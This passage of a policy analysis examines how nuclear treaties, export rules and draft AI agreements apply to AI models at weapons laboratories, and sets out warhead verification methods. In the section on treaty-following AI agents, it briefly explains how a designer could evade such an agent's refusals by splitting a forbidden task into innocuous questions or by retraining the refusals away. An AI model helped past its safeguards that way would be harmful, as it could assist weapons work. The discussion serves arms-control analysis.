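Wording closer to the laboratories' work also disappeared. The United Nations compared the first and last drafts and found that the last no longer contained criticism of arsenal modernisation or references to low-yield and subcritical testing. The president did not put any version to a decision, so the conference closed without an agreed document for the third time in a row. An agreed document would have been a political commitment and would not have changed Articles I or II.

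The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concluded that the NPT review conference had failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Before the conference, Alvira's *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (2025) had called earlier discussions of AI under the treaty vague and suggested starting with less sensitive uses, such as helping nuclear inspectors. That might get states talking, but it would postpone discussion of weapon design. Members of the prohibition treaty, who met in New York from 30 November, were also worried about AI in nuclear command and control, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

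Under the 2024 agreement between the US and China, humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. A military could honour that and still use AI to sort warnings of an attack. Reports on the US-China talks sometimes make the agreement sound broader than this. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), for example, describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

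The two countries came closest to addressing weapons assistance in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Resolution 1540 is also aimed at non-state actors.

The US and China gave different accounts of Trump and Xi's November meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Even Bessent's version would permit the use of AI at Los Alamos, where people approve the designs.

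A stricter agreement looks unlikely for now. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The planned incident channel would probably not cover the laboratories' models. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts expect it to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers.

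### A nuclear state's laboratory uses a model at home

Los Alamos runs o3 on its own computer, and the three laboratories have trained a joint model on their own documents. Articles I and II of the NPT do not forbid either activity, because neither helps a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons.

Critics can appeal to Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and disarming. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that this includes a duty to conclude those negotiations. Some lawyers argue that designing new warheads for decades to come is incompatible with that duty. The nuclear-weapon states reply that a duty to negotiate does not ban modernisation. NNSA's wish for weapons beyond those already planned supports the critics' case better than a study of ageing plutonium would.

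No court is likely to settle the argument. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued nuclear-armed states over disarmament in 2014. The International Court of Justice dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan for lack of jurisdiction, and a US appeals court ruled in 2017 that American judges could not enforce Article VI.

### Sharing a model with Britain

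Under their 1958 defence agreement, the United States and Britain share classified information about atomic weapons when the country that holds it decides the other needs it to improve its ability to design, develop and make such weapons. The agreement rules out the transfer of complete weapons, so it is consistent with the first promise in NPT Article I. The second promise doesn't apply, because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state. In 2024 the two governments made the agreement permanent by removing the expiry date from the part that covers transfers of nuclear material and equipment.

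If the laboratories sent Britain a copy of o3 that had run near secrets but had not been trained on them, the agreement would hardly matter once someone had checked the files, and the laboratories would mainly need OpenAI's permission and any necessary export licence. They would need the agreement to send weights trained on Restricted Data. Its definition of classified information includes materials and other matter with a security marking, so it would probably cover a file of weights.

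Officials would find it harder to decide that transferring a model's weights was necessary, because they can't check what the weights contain and would in effect have to approve everything in the training data. Britain and the United States also each need the other's consent before passing shared secrets to a third country. If both contributed data to a joint model, both would have to agree before France could receive it.

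In 2004 Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin advised campaign groups that it was strongly arguable that renewing the agreement would breach the NPT, chiefly because of Article VI. The British government maintains that the agreement is compatible with the treaty. The wording of Article I supports the government, but Article VI is more debatable. A shared model for designing new warheads would strengthen Singh and Chinkin's argument more than shared advice on preventing accidents would.

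### A company licenses the same model to a non-nuclear state's laboratory

Suppose OpenAI licensed o3 to a government laboratory in a country without nuclear weapons. The NPT would allow the laboratory to use it for medicine or reactor safety, and Article IV encourages the exchange of scientific information for peaceful uses. If the laboratory secretly used it to design a bomb, that country would probably be in breach of Article II, but whether the United States had broken Article I would depend on facts the treaty doesn't specify.

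Article I binds the government, and a company's sale is not automatically an act of the state. The government would be in a much worse legal position if it had approved the export while knowing about the weapons programme. Article I's phrase "in any way" is very broad, but under the general law of state responsibility, a state normally has to have knowledge to be responsible for helping another state break the law. Lawyers do not appear to have worked out how much a government would have to know about the use of a general-purpose AI model to be responsible.

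The United States also has export rules on nuclear assistance, known as Part 810 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). American companies need authorisation from the Department of Energy before they help foreigners with reactors or with producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Ordinary reactor work has a general authorisation for many friendly countries, but help with enrichment, or with extracting plutonium from used fuel, needs specific approval for every country. The rules can also apply when a foreign employee receives the technology inside the United States.

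Part 810 defines technical assistance to include instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting, which is a fairly good description of what people use chatbots for. But publicly available information is exempt, and a company can argue that its chatbot, trained on the internet, supplies little else. The argument is weaker if the model solves an enrichment problem that no published source has solved, and it fails if the company has fine-tuned the model on an enrichment plant's private data. The rules don't mention AI, and there appears to be no public guidance on whether the department would regard the weights, the answers or both as a transfer.

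Other rules mostly govern warhead design. Restricted Data may not leave the country without an agreement like Britain's, and arms-export law covers much of the remaining technical data. The Commerce Department also requires a licence to export ordinary goods and software, with exceptions for certain allies, if the exporter knows that someone will use them for research on a nuclear explosive. The Commerce controls generally don't apply to published software, so they offer little protection when the laboratory downloads a publicly available model.

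### A non-nuclear state trains its own model

Non-nuclear-weapon states may train models on their reactor records or on published physics. It is less clear whether they may train a model to design nuclear explosives, because Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids these states to "manufacture" a weapon but doesn't mention research or design.

William Foster, the US arms control chief, gave the Senate the classic American interpretation of the treaty in 1968. He said that facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation, and cited building a prototype as an example. On this view, a design model could be evidence of a breach before anyone had made any parts. The law professor Daniel Joyner has defended a narrower reading in which manufacture means physically building a weapon or its components. A state could then lawfully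 train its model and come very close to a bomb, as long as it built neither.

Iran is the closest precedent. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete. The agency's board then closed the matter without ruling on Article II. The US State Department had already decided in 2005 that Iran's wider weapons effort violated Article II.

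The nuclear deal with Iran, also concluded in 2015, was much more specific. Iran agreed not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. This ban would have covered a physics model of the kind the American laboratories are building, whether Iran trained it or ran someone else's. It is less clear whether the ban would have covered a language model that discusses weapon design without simulating anything.

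Both sides of the argument about Article II can cite the clause. The negotiators may have needed it because the NPT didn't already forbid such modelling, or they may only have wanted to prevent a dispute about whether it did. The clause applied only to Iran, which declared the deal over in October 2025.

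## Ways to write a weapons-assistance ban that covers or exempts these models

The Iran deal's clause on computer models applied only to Iran. A general weapons-assistance ban would cover states with and without nuclear weapons, so its drafters would have to decide whether Los Alamos could keep using o3 for weapons work while public models everywhere had to refuse such requests.

No government or research group appears to have published a draft ban that settles whether these models are covered. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in March 2025 that rules specifically for AI and nuclear weapons had not been discussed. According to SIPRI's summary of that year, the UN also discusses military and civilian AI in separate talks, and a commercial model on a weapons computer arguably belongs in both.

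### Government systems in recent draft treaties

The most detailed recent draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose staff think that AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft binds governments as well as companies, and its articles on training, chips and research contain no general exemption for the military.

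The draft's limits depend on the amount of computing, regardless of who owns the computer. Each state must declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples. Venado has 2,560 chips of about that power, or about 160 times the limit, so the United States would have to declare it and let others monitor how it is used.

The laboratories' training runs would mostly be too small to matter under this draft. A common estimate of the computing that a language model's training takes is:

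operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For one pass through Sandia's initial training set with the largest of the joint prototypes, this gives:

6 × 70 billion × 150 million ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

The draft by Scher and colleagues would make states report training runs above 10²² operations. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ and further training above 10²³ on existing models. Training a model on Sandia's documents once would take about 1/160 of the reporting threshold, so the laboratories could train on weapons data without anyone's approval. They could also keep asking o3 about warheads, because running existing models would stay legal. The draft is meant to stop companies and governments from building more capable AI, so it places few limits on weapons assistance.

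If the laboratories trained the same model on more data, about 24 billion tokens, they would have to give the treaty body's staff supervised access to all of it. American and Chinese inspectors would also both have to approve the run in writing. Scher and colleagues foresee that the data may be classified, and require access logs and protection against copying. These safeguards would hardly be enough for Restricted Data, because foreign inspectors would have no clearance to see it.

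The draft also allows lighter checks at sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but they worry that states could see different rules for different sites as unfair, which could damage the agreement. When the researchers published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

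Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a similar limit on training and recommends that it last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. States would also have a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. This argument is about AI development in general, but it presumably applies even more strongly to nuclear weapons.

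Governments have so far preferred texts that don't bind them. In 2024 more than 60 countries, including the United States and Britain but not China, endorsed guidelines in Seoul that call for safeguards against using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, as *International Guidelines for Military AI* reports. The guidelines mainly address the spread of such weapons. Less than five months after the Seoul summit, Los Alamos announced its plan to install OpenAI's models. At the next summit, in Spain in 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The signatories promised to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal.

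### Five possible clauses

Drafters could start with a total ban and narrow it in different ways. The example wording below does not come from any published draft.

| Choice | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Total ban | "No party shall develop, deploy or use an AI system to help anyone make, maintain or improve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons." |
| Military exemption | "The ban does not apply to AI systems that a state uses for military or national security purposes." |
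| Outsiders-only ban | "For nuclear weapons, the ban applies only to help for non-nuclear-weapon states and non-state actors." |
| Upkeep exemption | "The ban does not apply to work whose sole purpose is to keep existing nuclear weapons safe and reliable." |
| Air-gap exemption | "The ban does not apply to nuclear weapons work by AI systems that run only on declared, air-gapped computers." |

The verbs in the total ban matter as much as the exemptions. If the ban covered only help to "make" weapons, a laboratory could use AI to study ageing plutonium without an exemption, and might be tempted to describe most of its other work as upkeep. Adding "maintain or improve" would cover upkeep too, but would make the ban much harder for a nuclear-armed state to accept.

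The military exemption is simple to write but covers more than nuclear weapons. A government could use AI to design a nerve agent without violating the ban, though it would still violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. A careful drafter would limit the exemption to nuclear work or add that it doesn't weaken other treaties. The exemption also needs the words "national security", because one for "armed forces" might not cover NNSA, which belongs to a civilian department, or its laboratories, which private contractors run.

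Exempting the five nuclear-weapon states by name would be a serious mistake, because the companies with the most advanced public models are mostly in the United States and China. If the exemption applied to everything in those countries, ChatGPT could legally explain bomb design to anyone who asked.

### How the clauses would apply

| Case | Military exemption | Outsiders-only ban | Upkeep exemption | Air-gap exemption | Total ban |
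|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on Venado | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the question | Allowed, but preparing it elsewhere may not be | Banned for weapons work |
| Model trained on Restricted Data | Allowed | Allowed at home | Depends on its purpose | Allowed if every site is declared | Banned if built for weapons work |
| Aires Tide | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed if all the AI work happened there | Probably banned |
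| New warhead design | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Government testing of public models | Allowed | Allowed | Needs a testing clause | Allowed only on the declared computers | Needs a testing clause |

Of the five choices, only the total ban and the upkeep exemption would bar a laboratory from designing a new warhead with AI.

For o3, the commercial model on Venado, the upkeep exemption would apply to individual conversations. An engineer could legally ask it about old plutonium, then break the law by asking the same copy about a new warhead. The air-gap exemption avoids this problem because it applies whatever anyone asks. However, the model's guardrails had to be altered for national security work, and the company may have done that on its own computers before delivery. If so, a model configured for weapons work existed outside the place the exemption covers. Drafters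 could require companies to make such changes on the declared computer, or extend the exemption to preparing a model for it.

To cover the model trained on Restricted Data, the air-gap exemption would have to treat a closed network of declared sites as a single place. The three laboratories exchange weights during training, and each exchange would otherwise take the weights outside the exempt site. Under the outsiders-only ban, as under the NPT, the United States could send the finished model to Britain but not to Israel.

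Training on Restricted Data is also a poor test of whether a model is meant for weapons. A laboratory might train a model on classified reactor data for a peaceful purpose, and a commercial model never trained on classified data can help design a warhead if engineers give it the right documents. A ban that covered only models trained on weapons data would not cover o3.

Aires Tide is hard to classify because it carries no fissile material and can't explode. If its sensors help the laboratories check existing weapons, it could count as upkeep. But Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, presented it as a first demonstration of what AI could do for warhead design, so it would be hard to claim that upkeep was its only purpose. Under a total ban, the word "improve" would probably cover a vehicle meant to test weapon components, though a lawyer could argue that helping to build a test vehicle isn't helping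 with a weapon.

Testing a public model for dangerous answers is neither upkeep nor weapons design, so a drafter has to mention it explicitly. The closest published precedent is in Scher and colleagues' treaty, which lets the treaty body make exceptions for safety evaluations, but those exceptions concern the amount of training, not dangerous answers. A clause for a weapons-assistance ban might be: "Testing whether an AI system would assist with weapons does not count as assistance, provided that the tester destroys the answers afterwards." The air-gap exemption would cover tests on a classified computer, but not tests through a company's ordinary service.

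### Why upkeep and new design use the same model

Engineers use the same calculations to maintain existing weapons and to design new ones. This is a problem for the upkeep exemption, a compromise meant to let a state use AI for maintenance but not for design.

Take the heat shield of a test vehicle. Close to the existing design, engineers can estimate the effect of a small change from a single number *s*, the rate at which the temperature inside changes with the shield's thickness:

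change in temperature ≈ *s* × change in thickness

Suppose the simulations give *s* = −20 °C per millimetre. If age has worn half a millimetre off the shield, the inside gets about 10 °C hotter, and the engineers have to decide whether that is acceptable. A designer who wants a new vehicle to stay 40 °C cooler can use the same value to calculate that the shield needs two more millimetres, so working out *s* for upkeep also completes part of the design work.

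The same is true of more complicated parts. For upkeep, an engineer knows a part's dimensions and materials and calculates how it will perform. For a new design, the engineer starts from the desired performance and tries different dimensions and materials until the calculated performance matches it. A short program can repeat the upkeep calculation thousands of times with different inputs, and a current AI model could write that program in a few minutes.

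A language model that helps maintain existing weapons can use the same skills to help design new ones. It can find an old test report, set up a simulation or compare two materials without being told whether the result is for a repair or a new weapon. Fine-tuning the model on maintenance reports wouldn't prevent this, because those reports explain how the weapons work. The same physicists also do both jobs, so an exemption couldn't depend on who uses the model.

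A design project usually tries more variants than an upkeep study and moves further from existing weapons. But an upkeep study may also need thousands of simulations to allow for uncertainty in the measurements, so a large number of runs doesn't prove that anyone is designing a new weapon.

Even without AI, governments and their critics disagree about what counts as upkeep and what counts as a new weapon. The United States treated its B61-12 bomb as a life extension of older bombs. The B61-12 reused nuclear components, but its guided tail made it much more accurate, and critics said it was effectively a new weapon. An upkeep exemption would need a rule for such cases. It could, for example, allow AI only for weapon types on a dated list, and only if the work didn't increase their accuracy, range or explosive power. This would make the text clearer, but the evidence of compliance would still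 be classified.

### The case for exempting nuclear-armed states

No nuclear-armed state appears to have published a position on exempting AI models at weapons laboratories. The best available evidence comes from talks about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with little or no human oversight. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN in favour of negotiating rules for these weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

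Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva the next month ended with only a weakened pledge to discuss new rules within two years. About 100 countries had supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

A nuclear-armed state would probably begin its case for an exemption with deterrence. Its government believes that the weapons prevent a major war, and it gave up explosive testing on the understanding that computers could replace the tests. If the ban took away the best computing tools, the government could lose confidence in the weapons and feel pressure to test again. It also couldn't see whether a rival's secret laboratory was obeying the ban. Dawn quotes the Dutch defence minister, whose country has no nuclear weapons of its own, on this "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments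 want responsible limits on military AI but don't want to be the only ones restrained. A nuclear-armed state would conclude that it shouldn't sign without an exemption.

This argument is strong on what such states will sign but weaker on what they need. The United States maintained its arsenal for more than three decades after its last test without a commercial language model on Venado. A total ban would be much more disruptive if it also covered the simpler machine-learning tools inside physics programs, so a narrow definition of AI would answer part of the objection. The comparison with autonomous weapons is also limited, because China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan did not vote against the UN resolution.

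Instead of an exemption, the total ban might include a right to withdraw, so that a state could leave if its security required it. Finke suggests four months' notice for a treaty on large training runs, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a large AI data centre. The same notice would give other states less protection against weapons work. In a test on public papers, the laboratories trained their medium-sized prototype in only 28 hours, so a state could have a weapons model ready well before the notice expired.

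### The objection from states without nuclear weapons

Under the NPT, non-nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons, while five states kept theirs and promised to negotiate disarmament. If the new ban exempted those five states' laboratories, the other states could reasonably call it a second unequal bargain, this time over a much more widely useful technology. Their universities and companies would have to make AI models refuse questions about nuclear physics, while Los Alamos would get better models for designing warheads.

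No state seems to have made this argument about weapons-assistance bans, but it follows from what some have said about disarmament. In Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejects the idea that rising tensions justify delay and says they make disarmament more urgent. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, so its government can't easily be accused of asking others to give up weapons it has kept itself.

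Supporters of the outsiders-only ban could reply that it would add little to what these states have already promised, because the NPT forbids them to seek help with making nuclear weapons, whether from a person or an AI model. The ban would also help protect them, since they have good reason to worry about AI helping a neighbour or a terrorist group. This reply is fairly convincing on security, but the bargain would still be unequal. The exempt states could offer something in return, such as a promise not to use AI for new types of warhead, but for the United States that would mean giving up much of what NNSA says it wants from the technology.

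### The abolitionist case for a total ban

Supporters of abolition object to the weapons themselves, so a fairer exemption would not satisfy them. AllAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying at the November 2026 conference on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons that the weapons' "total elimination is the only guarantee they will never be used again". UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, rejected the idea that anyone can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly.

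What they said has a fairly clear implication for exemptions from an AI treaty, though neither of them was discussing those. A clause that permitted AI for "safe and reliable" nuclear weapons would write into a new treaty the claim that such weapons can be kept responsibly. Governments could then cite the clause for decades as proof that the world had accepted their laboratories' work. Parties to the prohibition treaty would also have a legal problem. They have promised not to assist anyone with nuclear weapons, so they might hesitate to endorse a text that lets others do so.

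A drafter could add the sentence "Nothing in this treaty recognises a right to possess nuclear weapons." This would help with the legal problem, and the nuclear-armed states would give up little by accepting it, but their laboratories would still be free to use the models. An abolitionist might do better to write the new ban so that it doesn't cover or mention nuclear-armed states' own laboratories, and to pursue those laboratories through the prohibition treaty.

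### The AI safety case for a narrow ban

AI safety researchers often start from interests that rival governments share. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours agreements that "coordinate countries around shared interests such as nonproliferation", which here means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. That passage doesn't discuss exemptions for weapons laboratories, but a ban that applied only to outsiders would fit its approach well. The United States, China and Russia may disagree about each other's warheads and still all want to keep chatbots from helping a terrorist group build a bomb.

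The argument for accepting such a ban also depends on who gains most from AI. A state with experienced weapon designers, an archive and its own plutonium may save time by using a model. A group or government with none of these would learn more from the same answers, though it would still need fissile material. If most of the added danger comes from new nuclear powers and non-state actors, a narrow ban could prevent much of it even if it exempted the weapons laboratories. It would also cover chemical and biological weapons.

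The risk is that governments could stop at a narrow ban and claim to have banned AI help with weapons of mass destruction, while using AI to build more of the most destructive kind. Even so, a narrow ban that the main AI powers sign seems more valuable than a total ban that binds mostly states without advanced AI companies. But it would be wrong to present the narrow ban as a limit on the arms race.

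### Models that move between commercial and exempt use

An exemption for government work has to apply to a particular copy of a model and its use, because the same model can be both commercial and governmental. OpenAI sold access to o3 worldwide while the weapons laboratories ran a copy. A rule for the model as a whole would either exempt the public version in ChatGPT or ban the laboratories' copy on Venado. Claude may also have had both kinds of use. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) states that US forces used it in the classified operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, although the details are unconfirmed and Anthropic would not comment.

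Critics could object that a company might improve a model in exempt use and then sell the improved version. This is a serious danger only if someone has fine-tuned the model on weapons data, because putting those weights into a public product could then spread secrets to millions of users.

A one-way rule would deal with most of this. It could be worded, "Weights may enter an exempt computer but may not leave it, and nothing derived from them may leave without review." A company whose model had only been run on the exempt computer would lose almost nothing, because it already has the original. For a model trained on Restricted Data, American secrecy law probably already requires something similar. The rule would have to allow transfers between declared sites, or the laboratories couldn't train their joint model.

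Controlling what people learn is harder. OpenAI researchers with security clearances advise the laboratories, and they might notice that a model often makes a certain kind of mistake in physics simulations. Without revealing a secret, they could suggest that the next public model get more training on that kind of problem. The laboratories could then install the improved model, and OpenAI would have used exempt work to make a commercial product better at weapons-related physics. There is no public evidence that this has happened. A ban could require a record of such advice, but the advice would be hard to separate from ordinary improvements in science and engineering.

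Governments might also secretly move models into exempt use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could let a state prove that its civilian AI systems run only in known civilian data centres and not secretly in military ones. The copy on Venado would be a declared exception. The chips could work for models whose owners keep the weights on them, but not for the openly released Llama models that the laboratories trained further, because anyone can copy the released weights to an ordinary computer without telling Meta.

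The air-gap exemption encourages states to put AI where outsiders have the most trouble seeing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, since an inspection could reveal unrelated secrets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of banning data centres in bunkers and submarines. A compromise would be to exempt only a few declared computers, housed above ground and limited in size. The size limit would have to be generous for the United States to agree, since Venado is already large and the laboratories are about to get two more supercomputers.

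### Projects that a state labels defensive

Any government can call its weapons work defensive, and many officials will sincerely believe it. Williams argues that faster warhead design makes nuclear competition less likely, so if "defensive" or "protective" work were exempt, he could describe a new warhead as a contribution to peace. His Russian counterpart could do the same. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) criticises the broader habit of treating military AI as a special case, after the first UN exchange on the subject in June 2026. SecurityWeek complains that the Council of Europe's AI convention stops governments from misusing AI against people "unless through the national security exemption".

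Treaties can't avoid referring to purposes entirely, since the same germ can go into a vaccine trial or a weapon, but drafters can choose purposes that are easier to check. "Defence" covers almost anything an army does. "Tracing stolen nuclear material" or "preventing an accidental explosion" covers much less, and a government couldn't plausibly claim that a new missile warhead was for tracing stolen material. The text could also require a state to declare each exempt project before it starts, so that the state couldn't invent a defensive purpose after others had discovered the work.

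Software might help to enforce the distinction. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Such an agent on Venado could help predict how an old component will age but refuse to help raise a warhead's explosive power. But a designer could split the forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, and for the reasons given above, the agent often could not tell repair from design. The laboratory also has the weights, so it could train the refusals away. Such agents would be more useful for preventing careless breaches than for stopping a government that wanted to cheat.

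The outsiders-only ban largely avoids the argument about labels because it depends on who receives the help. Calling a project defensive doesn't change whether the recipient is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Companies might have trouble finding out who a customer really is, but exporters already face that problem under export controls, and it doesn't require companies to judge anyone's intentions.

### States outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

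The outsiders-only ban has to define outsiders. Under the NPT's definition, they would include India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined that treaty, and North Korea, whose withdrawal the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate, according to Finke. Parties to the ban could not let an AI system help these four states' weapons laboratories, and if the four joined, they would have to stop using AI for their own weapons. They would be very unlikely to join on those terms, and India in particular has a large AI industry that a ban ought to cover.

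Drafters could instead exempt every state that had nuclear weapons on a certain date. India might accept that, but many NPT members would object that it rewarded states for staying outside the treaty or, in North Korea's case, for breaking it. The exemption would also need some way to establish that Israel qualifies, since Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

A ban based on borders would not need a list of states. It could read, "No party shall let an AI system help anyone outside its own government and contractors make nuclear weapons." India and the United States could both sign this without anyone deciding whether India is a nuclear-weapon state. The NPT would still apply to other states' own programmes. The main drawback is that the clause would stop the United States from sharing a weapons model with Britain. The two governments would presumably ask for an exception,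 and other states would then ask why only those two should have one.

A state can also accept a treaty's rules without joining it. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by its principles and lets international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for their AI treaty, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. The nuclear arrangement works partly because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons to exempt.

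A ban could follow the precedent of India's nuclear deal. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors, which international inspectors can visit, from its military ones, which they can't. In 2008 the countries that control most nuclear exports allowed their companies to engage in civilian nuclear trade with India. An AI ban could similarly cover India's public models and data centres but exempt a declared weapons computer. Pakistan asked for a similar nuclear deal and didn't get one, so it would probably demand the same terms as India under an AI ban.

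## What inspectors could check without seeing nuclear secrets

However governments worded a weapons-assistance ban, other states would want evidence that the weapons laboratories were obeying it. The laboratories could not show a foreign inspector what their engineers ask an AI model, because the questions and answers contain nuclear secrets. Arms control experts have worked for about thirty years on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design.

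Past treaties mostly avoided that problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over about 50 years. The US-Russian agreements limit deployed weapons, and inspectors can check those limits by counting silos, submarines and bombers, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). A treaty on warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would need a way to tell a real warhead from a fake in a sealed container.

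### Confirming a warhead behind a barrier

An inspector can check an object for attributes, which are a few unclassified properties that both sides agree on, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Alternatively, the inspector can compare the object with a template, which is a detailed radiation pattern from a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Attribute checks are easier to agree on than template checks, but easier to cheat. If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms and a warhead contained 4, the host could remove nearly half the plutonium and still pass. A template check would reveal the missing plutonium, but the template itself is secret.

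With either method, the instrument collects classified data, so engineers put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier is a computer that analyses the data and shows only a green or red light. The host has to make sure that nothing else gets out. The inspector needs to know that the host hasn't wired the light to stay green, which is a serious risk because the equipment usually stays with the host between inspections.

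The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed a system for checking plutonium without revealing classified information in the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996. It covered plutonium that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes, not complete warheads. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, inspectors would check three attributes behind an information barrier: whether plutonium was present, its mix of isotopes and its mass. They would then seal and monitor the container so they wouldn't have to rely on repeated measurements.

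Shea (2001) noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that neither the United States nor Russia had yet legally committed to accepting these inspections. The initiative solved much of the technical problem, but the governments lost interest, and it ended in 2002 before the method was used. Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

Britain and Norway tested whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify warhead dismantlement. Hoibraten (2011) calls their project the first such collaboration between a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear one. In June 2009 they swapped roles at a mock dismantlement site in Norway, with Norwegians as the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons as the inspectors. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that the exercise included the first field test of the project's information barrier, using two prototypes. Because no real warhead was involved,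 the exercise showed that the procedures could work but not that Britain would give Norwegian inspectors access to a real one.

### Comparing objects without measuring the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted an instrument that never collects the secret. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

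In an example that uses marbles, a host wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, picking a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts them to check that the host has been honest. The host then empties one bag into each of the remaining two buckets, and the inspector counts the totals. If they match, the bags held the same number, but the inspector can't work out what it was.

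*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a way to do this with neutrons. A machine fires neutrons through an object, and an array of detectors on the other side counts how many arrive at each point. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image. Suppose that the target is 5,000 counts and that 3,200 neutrons would reach a certain detector through a genuine warhead:

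preloaded count + measured count = 1,800 + 3,200 = 5,000

A genuine warhead produces about 5,000 counts at every point, so the image is blank. If the host has altered the object so that only 2,900 neutrons arrive at a point, the total there is 4,700. The shortfall of 300 would stand out because random variation is about √5,000 ≈ 71 counts.

A dishonest host could load one array to suit the genuine reference and another to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which array goes with which object. The host then has a 50% chance of being right each time, so the chance of catching the fraud in five rounds is:

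1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%

Glaser (2015) rounds this to 95%. In the 2012 simulations, a similar method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that a team including Glaser and Goldston later compared real objects in a laboratory without revealing their structure. This is good evidence that the physics works, but inspectors would still need a reference warhead they had reason to believe was genuine.

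### Managed access

Inspectors also have to get to the warhead, which usually means walking through a classified facility. Under managed access, the host decides what they see on the way and can choose the route, cover equipment and provide escorts. The UK-Norway Initiative also required the visitors to avoid learning anything that could help spread nuclear weapons.

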